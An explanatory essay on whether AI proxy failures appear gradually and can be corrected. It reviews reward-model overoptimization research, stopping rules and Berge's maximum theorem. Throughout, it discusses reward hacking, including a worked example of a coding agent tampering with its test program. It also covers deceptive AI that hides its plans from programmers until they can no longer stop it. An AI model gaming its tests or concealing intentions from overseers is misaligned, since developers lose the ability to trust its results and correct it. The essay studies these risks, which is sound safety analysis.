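# The gradualist reply that proxy failures appear incrementally and can be caught

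## The argument and the five conditions it needs

Developers usually train an AI system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, because what they want is hard to measure directly. For example, they train a chatbot to get higher ratings from people, or a coding system to pass more automatic tests. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a strong enough system will find ways of scoring well that its developers would reject. The gradualist reply is that systems get stronger step by step, so developers will see this happen while a system is still fairly weak. The damage is small at that point, and developers can correct the fault before a stronger system repeats it on a larger scale.

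Suppose the manager of a call centre wants callers to hang up with their problems solved. This is the target, meaning what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it (some authors call it the "true objective"). Checking whether each problem was solved would cost too much, so the manager counts closed calls per hour and pays a bonus based on the count. The count is the proxy, the score that staff work to raise in place of the target.

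With a small bonus, staff keep better notes and learn the common answers, so the count goes up and more callers get help. With a larger bonus, they start hurrying people off the line, so the count still goes up but fewer problems get solved. This is an example of divergence, in which the proxy rises while the target stalls or falls. The size of the bonus corresponds to optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for a high proxy score. In machine learning, the pressure comes from more training steps, a larger model, more answers drawn before picking the best-scoring one, or a wider range of available actions.

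The optimum is the option with the highest proxy score among those the system can reach. A worker with only a telephone scores highest by picking up and hanging up at once. If the worker can also edit the phone software, the optimum becomes a script that opens and closes ten thousand calls an hour with nobody on the line. Machine-learning researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that fails the target.

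### Why the highest score may be somewhere strange

The phone script is a mild case of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, named "edge instantiation". *Edge instantiation*, on Arbital, a reference website about making AI systems pursue what people intend, defines it as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for most scores anyone might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution is at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, and people would see it as a weird instance of the goal or not an instance at all.

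The standard illustration comes from a real proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A system maximizing the number of smiles it gets from a given amount of matter should make each one as small as it can, and nothing in the goal sets a lower limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. The molecular faces would therefore result from a systematic tendency of optimization, not just from an unlucky reading of a vague instruction.

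Putting a ceiling on the score does not obviously help, because an agent can still try to raise the probability that it has reached the ceiling. Suppose an agent gets a score of 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. It fills the cauldron and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. To raise that to 99.99%, it builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, which floods the room.

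Edge instantiation concerns where strong search ends up, while Arbital's *Context disaster* concerns how much anyone can learn beforehand by watching a weaker system. The article compares observations to draws from barrels. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about later draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B. If the weak system's behaviour is barrel A and the strong system's behaviour is barrel B, a long run of good behaviour from the weak system guarantees nothing about the strong one. The article acknowledges that draws from one barrel can be informative about a similar one, so its case rests on specific reasons to expect the barrels to differ.

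One reason is that a stronger system chooses from a longer list. Write V for the value of an outcome to people, with zero for never running the system at all, and U for the score that the system maximizes. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of policies open to the weak system and Π₂ the wider set open to the strong one. Leaving out everyone's uncertainty about outcomes, a context disaster of this kind occurs when

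V(the policy in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0, but V(the policy in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0.

Suppose a weak system and a stronger one both maximize the same proxy U, which is smiles. The weak system can get them only by doing its job well, while the stronger one can also get them by administering heroin.

Another reason is that a system that understands its developers may strategically behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this scenario the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky compares it to a deal in which somebody is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday and would then have the chance to steal ten billion. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not reveal whether they are honest, since an honest partner and a con man would both pay. The article's remaining category covers systems that go wrong in other ways when they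 do more computation, for instance because they start to take seriously exotic hypotheses that a weaker version never considered.

Arbital accepts that small failures can come first. In its fable about the smile-maximizing AI, the system controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling people makes them smile. The programmers notice and reprogram it. When it later thinks of heroin, it remembers how they reacted to the tickling and keeps quiet. The article on edge instantiation also allows that such mistakes might appear early "in an initially noncatastrophic way that seemed easily patched", and predicts that developers would wrongly conclude they had learned to handle them. Both sides can therefore agree that early failures will happen, but they disagree about how many dangerous failures will be preceded by such warnings and how much developers can learn from them.

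### The reply as an argument

The philosopher John Danaher stated an early version of the argument as the "safety test objection". It holds that developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and that rigorous testing should show whether it is safe. The gradualist version replaces the single test with a long series of tests on increasingly capable systems. Each system differs only slightly from the one before, and developers test it before moving on to the next.

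Much of the gradualist reply's appeal comes from dropping an assumption in the older case for alarm. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumed that very capable AI would probably arrive in a sudden jump. According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, the book's claim that trial and error cannot solve the alignment problem depends on that assumption. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) discussed with the researcher Ben Garfinkel the "brain in a box" picture, in which one system leaps far ahead of everything before it, and what smooth progress would imply instead. Without a jump, trial and error becomes an option again. But the formula above needs only a longer list of options with a worse item at the top, and that list can grow one item at a time.

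Smoothness alone, then, does not deliver the conclusion. Written out in full, the reply needs five conditions:

1. Optimization pressure rises in small steps.
2. When the proxy and the target first diverge, the failure is small.
3. Somebody observes the failure and recognizes it as one.
4. The repair removes the cause of the failure.
5. All of this happens before any irreversible harm.

Therefore, developers can correct each divergence before it does serious harm.

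The call centre shows how each condition can fail while the ones before it hold. The first fails if the manager raises the bonus by ten pounds a month and then by two hundred in one month, so that nobody sees what staff would have done in between. The second fails if the manager keeps to ten pounds, but at some point the bonus becomes large enough to make writing the phone script worthwhile, and staff go from helping callers to helping none. The third fails if the decline is slow but the manager looks only at the count. The fourth fails if the manager notices and stops paying for calls shorter than a minute, but staff respond by keeping callers on hold for sixty-one seconds. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most like the forbidden one among those the rule still allows. The fifth fails if the manager would have found the right repair by Friday, but staff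 mishandle a call about a gas leak on Thursday.

### Some failures, or every dangerous one

In its weak form, the reply is that some failures give warning. In its strong form, it is that every dangerous failure is preceded by a smaller one with the same cause. Examples of failures that gave warning are plentiful, and one is enough to prove the weak form, but no number of them can prove a claim about every dangerous failure.

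Safety requires the strong form, at least for failures that nobody can undo. Suppose a system could do irreversible harm in a hundred ways, and each has a 99% chance of giving a usable early warning, independently of the others. The chance that all hundred give one is about 37%. Shared causes would improve the odds, because one warning could then cover several dangers. How much depends on whether the repair reaches the shared cause, and therefore on the fourth condition.

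Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky over these questions, draws nearly the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), and in effect accepts the weak form but not the strong one. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He points to toy models of alignment failure that researchers can already study.

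Christiano is also fairly pessimistic about what people will do with the lessons. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late, and there may be no "fire alarm" that gets everyone to agree on the danger. In an older exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried most about whether anything would test his disagreement with Christiano before the critical stage.

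Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, came closer to the strong form in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah thought AI systems would probably have survivable failures before any failure big enough to wipe out humanity, and expected researchers to learn from the smaller ones. This was the most important of several reasons for Shah's very rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Shah thought such a catastrophe would almost certainly involve deception by the AI, and would be very surprised if no earlier, lesser case had revealed such deception.

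The interviewers then asked whether people might see the early deception and mistake it for an ordinary malfunction. Shah found that strange but had no particular argument against it. This possibility is a weakness in the strong form of the argument, because a warning that everybody misreads meets the second condition but fails the third.

### Adoption, capability and failure

The best-known recent versions of the reply disagree about what is gradual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is adoption in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which presents AI as a "normal technology". Organizations give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical settings, and a system that takes commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests". Their example is a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible".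 If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. They call this a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because risk arises mainly when people put systems to use. In support, they cite their survey of about fifty uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most users still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

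Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples fits the claim about earlier tests less well. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical-software company Epic, looked accurate in internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly use the case to explain why careful organizations move slowly, but the tool had passed the less critical test and then failed where patients depended on it.

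OpenAI's version of the argument concerns the systems themselves. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives at a single moment, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI acted on that picture when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now believes in a "continuous world", where AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It therefore follows a policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases each system, watches what happens, and adjusts. But it describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not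 definitive" for later ones, which weakens the inference from one system to the next.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the most exact statement of gradual capability. Its assumption of "approximate continuity" is that general capabilities should rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. The paper assumes nothing about how fast this happens in calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make those inputs grow very fast.

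Their assumption allows for surprises that are small, rare and narrow. A model should not go from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step, surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and a sudden gain should stay within one skill. They cite a finding that researchers could predict scores on broad sets of tasks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is good evidence against enormous leaps, but it gives only a rough forecast of any particular ability.

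Shah and colleagues argue from continuity that developers can plan for the next several increases in scale and leave arbitrarily powerful systems for later. In the interview reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah puts the usual planning horizon at between three months and five years. But for the most severe risks, Shah and colleagues write that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding how to respond. In their view, continuity justifies extrapolating from trends, but precautions have to be in place before the predicted risks arrive.

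Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, distinguished more sharply between capability and behaviour in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Shah thought an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next was pretty unlikely, but that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a great deal between versions. That tendency depends on details of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model acts, where small changes can have big effects. In the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, Shah still expects to see many of the underlying problems in advance, but adds that safety techniques must carry over from systems too weak to take control to systems that could, and must cope with an AI that waits until it could take control before misbehaving.

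Christiano expects progress to be gradual in two ways. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he thinks each advance will probably add a little capability and be put to wide economic use by several actors before the next one builds on it. Christiano may since have become less sure of the timing. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports hearing from him that a slow takeoff is now only 40% likely, meaning that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

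Other researchers infer directly from smooth progress that failures will be survivable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from 2026, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso expects that no single model will gain a decisive advantage, because each new model requires capital and improves slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth so far. The argument draws a conclusion about the size of failures from reasons about capability and resources.

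That step needs its own premise, because gradual adoption, gradual capability and gradual failure can each occur without the other two. For example, adoption could be gradual while capability and failure are sudden. Hospitals might adopt a diagnostic system far better than any before it, ward by ward over ten years. It could work well everywhere until a shortage of a common drug exposes its one serious fault, and every ward gets bad advice in the same week.

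Capability can increase gradually while deployment and behavior change suddenly. For example, a phone assistant might be only slightly more capable than last month's version, but an automatic update could put it on every phone overnight, and a small change in post-training could have made it much more likely to deceive.

Failure can also be gradual when a system's improvement and rollout are sudden. For example, a video site might replace its recommendation program with a much stronger one and move every viewer over on the same day. If the new program keeps adjusting itself to raise viewing time, viewers might become slightly less satisfied each week, slowly enough that anyone who asks them about it can notice the decline.

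Each kind of gradualness supports a different part of the argument. Gradual failure is the second condition. Gradual adoption mostly supports the fifth, by limiting how much harm a fault can do before somebody finds it. Gradual capability supports the first, but only partly, because pressure also depends on which actions a system can take. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects trouble particularly when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because their range of possible actions "expands radically after that threshold".

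The third and fourth conditions depend on what people look at and what they do next, and a smooth curve doesn't guarantee either. On observation, Shah and colleagues argue sensibly for wide release because users between them are likely to discover a capability that the developer missed. The case that people will repair the problems they find is weaker. In the AI Impacts interview, Shah's evidence that researchers fix causes rather than symptoms was the large body of work on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the right decision for society because the benefits outweighed the harm.

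## When the target declines smoothly, and when to stop

The gradualist reply is strongest when the target rises with optimization pressure, levels off and then declines slowly, and developers can measure it throughout. Optimizing somewhat too far then does little harm, and developers can return to an earlier setting. Experiments on language models have produced many curves of this shape, which researchers call overoptimization curves.

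### How researchers traced the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It concerns reward models, neural networks that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Chatbot developers can use a reward model's scores as a proxy for human approval.

Tracing a whole curve with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model and defined the target as the score it gave. This let them compute the target for any answer. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

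They optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the chatbot itself in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured the pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized chatbot has moved from the original. Each answer the optimized chatbot gives has a probability ratio, which is its probability under the optimized chatbot divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimized chatbot's answers. It is zero if the two chatbots behave identically. If the optimized chatbot always gives the same answer, and the original gave that answer once in a hundred times, the divergence is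 ln 100, or about 4.6. The researchers plotted their curves against the square root of the divergence, d = √KL.

For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence directly. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the original chatbot's answers that score lower on the proxy. Keeping the best of n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor is

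KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, if a chatbot only ever gives one answer, sampling it more times does not change its output. The formula is exact when ties are negligible and each answer is rare.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the target, measured as the gain over the original chatbot:

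- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a governs the initial rise and b the decline. Both depend on the proxy and the method, and b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still held. The gradualist reply depends on this kind of inference, from what happens under weak pressure to what will happen under stronger pressure.

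### What overshooting costs

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The target's gain is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL | d | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
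| 24,000,000 | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The best number of answers to draw per question is about 147. A developer who draws twice as many loses less than 1% of the gain, and one who draws 1,000 still keeps 95% of it. Losing all of it takes about 24 million answers. Anyone who checks the target occasionally will notice the decline long before that.

The same constants in the reinforcement-learning formula would put the peak at d ≈ 20 and the return to zero at d ≈ 55. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer, because a and b are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the target improved and while it got worse.

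Two other findings favour the reply. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) reached its peak target score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and target scores was about as large. The stronger system did not exploit the proxy more, although the comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty, which subtracts points from the score as the chatbot moves away from its starting behaviour, had about the same effect on the target as stopping the training earlier.

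Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas may break down for systems that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their chatbots were too weak to do. The gold model also replaced human judgment entirely, so the experiment could not detect any difference between what people choose and what they really want.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement-learning formula also fit other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The target was how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the chatbot's answers to those in the dataset. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

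Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of KL or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Developers should therefore let the permitted KL grow in line with ln M, because a lower limit gives up improvement that the data could support and a higher one risks overoptimization.

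Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. Ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. With more data it makes sense to stop later, but squaring the number of comparisons raises the gain in the idealized formula by only about 41%.

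An imperfect proxy is not enough to make the target fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the target plus a constant, which still ranks every answer correctly even though every value is wrong. Random error is not enough either. Suppose the proxy is the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average on the target. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the target still rises on average as the proxy score rises.

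Very large errors change this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common. With light tails, relaxing the KL penalty lets the target rise without limit. With heavy tails, a system can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while doing no better on the target than the original model, even under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that looked light-tailed, but they point out that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward may have them.

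In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when the target has an upper and a lower limit. With normal errors that are independent of the target, the average target climbs towards its maximum. If large errors become rarer at a fixed exponential rate, the average levels off. With heavier-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the level of a randomly chosen answer, because an extreme score no longer distinguishes a good answer from a bad one with a huge error. The worst case arises when the proxy is least reliable on bad answers, because even normal errors can then push the target below that of a random answer.

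Gui and colleagues found that declines were uncommon among real reward models. They examined 13 models on five tasks, with the number of answers per question (n) going up to 32. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by proxy score was worse than average. In one of those six, correctness peaked at n = 2, then fell by about 6 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points, though a developer who compared one answer with two would have seen the problem.

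### Can the target turn more than once?

If the target could turn only once, deciding when to stop would be simple. A developer who saw it start to fall would know they had just passed the best setting. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the expected target either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

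When that point is a peak, they call it the hacking threshold. They formally define the threshold as the largest setting beyond which the target is always lower. If the curve keeps falling after the peak, every later setting also meets this condition, so there is no largest one. In practice, they compute the peak.

The theorem applies to sampling methods in which more pressure shifts probability steadily towards answers with higher proxy scores, and the proportional change in an answer's probability increases with its score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The target only has to be bounded and never negative. This is a weak restriction, since adding a constant makes any bounded target non-negative without changing where it turns.

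It is also too weak for the conclusion. Suppose the average target of answers at proxy rank u is

r(u) = u − u⁵ + 0.5u⁵⁰.

This is bounded and never negative for ranks from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, its expected value is

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 5) + 0.5n/(n + 50).

The value rises from 0.34 at n = 1 to 0.40 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 around n = 23, and rises again to 0.48 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice, so the theorem as stated is false.

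The proof misapplies an older result that averaging a fixed function over such a family of distributions cannot create extra changes of sign. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the target multiplied by a factor that describes how the probabilities shift as n grows. That factor depends on n, so the function is not fixed and the result does not apply.

Gui and colleagues prove a version of the gradualist reply. They plot the average target against proxy rank and show that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turning points than this plot. An additional answer changes the result only when it beats the best proxy score so far, and that best score moves towards the top rank as n grows. If the plot has a single peak, larger values of n therefore put more weight on the falling side, so once an additional answer stops helping on average, it never helps again. The theorem needs an assumption about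 how the target varies with the proxy score, which developers can check only by measuring the target.

The assumption can fail if some questions peak early and others late, because averaging them can produce several peaks even if each question has only one. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting separate groups of questions in that case.

If the target changes direction several times, a developer who stops at the first decline can miss a later recovery. In the example above, stopping at n = 3 gives up the higher values beyond n = 1,000. A recovery can also mislead developers who continue. Subtracting 0.5u⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ from r(u) adds a flaw confined to roughly the top fifty-thousandth of answers. The expected target is still 0.47 at n = 1,000, so a developer would see a dip followed by a good recovery, but it falls to 0.02 at n = 1,000,000.

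Gui and colleagues show that if two targets differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n averages differ by at most n·δ times the target's range. A flaw in the top ten-thousandth of ranks can change the average by no more than 1% of the range at n = 100, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. They conclude that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at values of n larger than the number of answers in the set, and they advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond that number.

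### Stopping without measuring the target

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stopping rule that needs no measurements of the target during training. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. They explain the law geometrically for small artificial worlds, where an agent has a limited number of situations it can be in and actions it can take.

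We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. The lists of frequencies for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's measures how much the two disagree.

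Training on the proxy is like walking through a room in the proxy's direction. In the open, the target rises too, as long as the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's. At a wall, the walker can't go straight and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the target.

For example, suppose the proxy increases fastest to the north and the target increases fastest 40 degrees west of north. The walker, heading north, reaches a wall and slides along it, 60 degrees east of north. Each metre now raises the proxy by 0.5, half as much as before, but the target falls by 0.17 because the walker is moving at 100 degrees to the target's direction. Each further wall slows the proxy's increase and may turn the walker in a direction that lowers the target.

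The stopping rule uses that slowdown. Suppose developers know that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ. A step can't lower any target within that angle if it raises the proxy at no less than sin θ times the maximum rate. Training should stop before the first step that falls short. With θ = 40 degrees, the minimum is 0.64 of the maximum rate, so the walker stops at the wall. If the developers had wrongly believed that θ was 20 degrees, the minimum would have been 0.34, and the walker would have kept going while the target fell.

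Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of artificial worlds, rewards and settings. Without it, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. This is because it stops when any target within the angle could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. If the wall in the example had led 60 degrees *west* of north, the target would have risen by 0.94 per metre and the rule would still have stopped the walker.

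Changing the optimization method can also prevent a decline, without the need to stop. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) modifies best-of-n to limit how far it shifts towards answers the original model would rarely give, and proves that the modified method's performance does not fall as n grows.

### How steep the fall can be, and how to find the peak

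Even when the target has only one turning point, the damage beyond it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an answer's value equals its proxy rank, between 0 and 1, except that each answer in the top millionth has a value of −1,000. The expected target peaks once, at 0.94 when n is about 31, then falls to near zero at n = 1,000 and about −9 at n = 10,000.

A developer would probably miss this decline even when measuring the target directly. At n = 1,000, only about one run in a thousand produces a harmful answer. A developer who does a hundred test runs has a 90% chance of seeing none, and would record an average close to 1. The expected value declines smoothly, but each outcome is either excellent or disastrous. This matters for the reply's second condition, because a small fall in the average does not mean the first failure will be small.

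In best-of-n, doubling n shifts at most a quarter of the probability from some ranks to others, so it can lower the expected target by at most a quarter of the difference between the best and worst possible values. This limit is reassuring if the worst answer is a clumsy summary, but much less so if it is an instruction that destroys a company's records. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in general, because a small increase in pressure can move the optimum to a very different policy.

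Finding the peak requires information about the target. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and target scores, which it uses to find the value of n at which the target stops changing. On a curve that turns twice, that could be the bottom of the dip rather than the peak. Gui and colleagues use labelled answers to check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average, and if so they limit n. In the six coding cases, this raised correctness by about 9 percentage points on answers set aside for testing. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler rule for training runs. It ends a run after a chosen number of consecutive declines in a separate evaluation score and keeps the best version from before the declines. How well the rule works depends on how closely that score tracks the target.

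The alternative is to assume a limit on the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way developers built the proxy, or from expert judgments of the target. If the estimate is too low, the rule may in the worst case give no protection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead assumes a known correlation r between proxy and target across the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. It derives a guaranteed minimum improvement in the target, which grows with the proxy score and shrinks as the new policy moves away from the reference.

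Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy (the measure Liu and colleagues use) is 2, the target improves by at least 0.2 standard deviations. At a divergence of 5, the guaranteed minimum change is −0.4, so the target may have got worse. The correlation doesn't constrain the target for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

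## When a small increase in pressure moves the optimum far

Best-of-n shifts probability between answers gradually, but a system that always takes the highest-scoring option can switch all at once. The call-centre staff do this when the bonus becomes large enough to make the phone script worthwhile.

### Two strategies that cross

Suppose a coding agent has b hours of computing time and earns points from automatic tests. It can work honestly for 4√b points, since each extra hour helps less than the one before. Or it can tamper with the test program, which takes two hours to set up and then earns three points an hour, for a total of 3(b − 2). Points earned honestly reflect working code, so the target equals the score, but tampering adds nothing to the target. The agent can use only one strategy and always picks the one that earns more points.

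| Hours (b) | Honest score | Tampering score | Agent's score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 4.90 | 8.85 | 8.70 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| 4.97 | 8.92 | 8.91 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| 4.98 | 8.93 | 8.94 | 8.94 | 0 |
| 5.50 | 9.38 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 0 |

The strategies tie at about 4.97 hours. Between the third and fourth rows, the agent gets 36 more seconds. Its score goes up by 0.02 and the target falls from 8.9 to 0.

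This combination of a steady score and a sudden change in behaviour is an instance of Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in mathematical economics. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge’s maximum theorem*, gives a compact statement. Write θ for the pressure, C(θ) for the set of options available at that pressure, and f(θ, x) for the score of option x. The best attainable score is

v(θ) = the maximum of f(θ, x) over all x in C(θ).

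By the theorem, v(θ) is continuous if three conditions hold. First, the score must vary continuously with both the pressure and the option. Second, the set of options must always be nonempty and compact. For options described by a list of numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its edges. Third, the set must change continuously with the pressure, so no option can suddenly appear or vanish far from the others.

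The guarantee for the best options themselves is weaker. As the pressure approaches some level, the best options must get close to options that are best at that level. Honest work and tampering tie for best at 4.97 hours, so this condition holds even if the agent works honestly just below that level and tampers just above it.

The switch shows up in the proxy as a jump in the score's slope, from about 0.9 points per hour to 3. This holds generally, since a strategy that overtakes another must be gaining at least as fast when it does so. But the steeper slope appears only after the switch, and a real breakthrough in honest work would look the same. The sudden change gives developers a reason to inspect what the agent is doing, though the harm has already started by then.

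AI students see such switches in small "grid worlds", where an agent moves between squares and collects rewards. In *Exercise 17.7*, a textbook problem, students must find every reward level at which the best policy changes, using the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward. The University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* presents the best policies for one such world under five headings, from "when life is quite unpleasant" to "when life is good".

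Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies Berge's theorem to language models trained by reinforcement learning, varying the reward function instead of the pressure. If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every action, the best attainable values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. No such limit holds for the optimal policy. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the single best action. Xu uses this to explain reported cases of deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions. The explanation is plausible, but a sudden change in a trained model doesn't show that two strategies had tied, since training can also change behaviour quickly in other ways.

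### What rules a jump out

A jump of this kind requires a tie for best between options that are far apart. Such ties cannot occur if the set of options is convex and the score is strictly concave. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. A score is strictly concave if a mixture of two different options always scores more than the same mixture of their scores. If two different options tied for best, the option halfway between them would score higher than either, which is impossible. Each pressure therefore has only one best option, and by Berge's theorem that option moves continuously as pressure changes.

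Suppose tampering takes no time to set up and the agent can divide its time, spending x hours on honest work and b − x on tampering. The score is 4√x + 3(b − x), which is strictly concave in x. Honest work adds points at a rate above three per hour only until x reaches 4/9, or about 27 minutes. The agent therefore works honestly for the first 27 minutes and tampers for the rest. As b increases from zero, the target rises to 2.7 and stops there while the score keeps rising. Developers who measure the target can see it stall at a budget of about half an hour, as gradualists predict.

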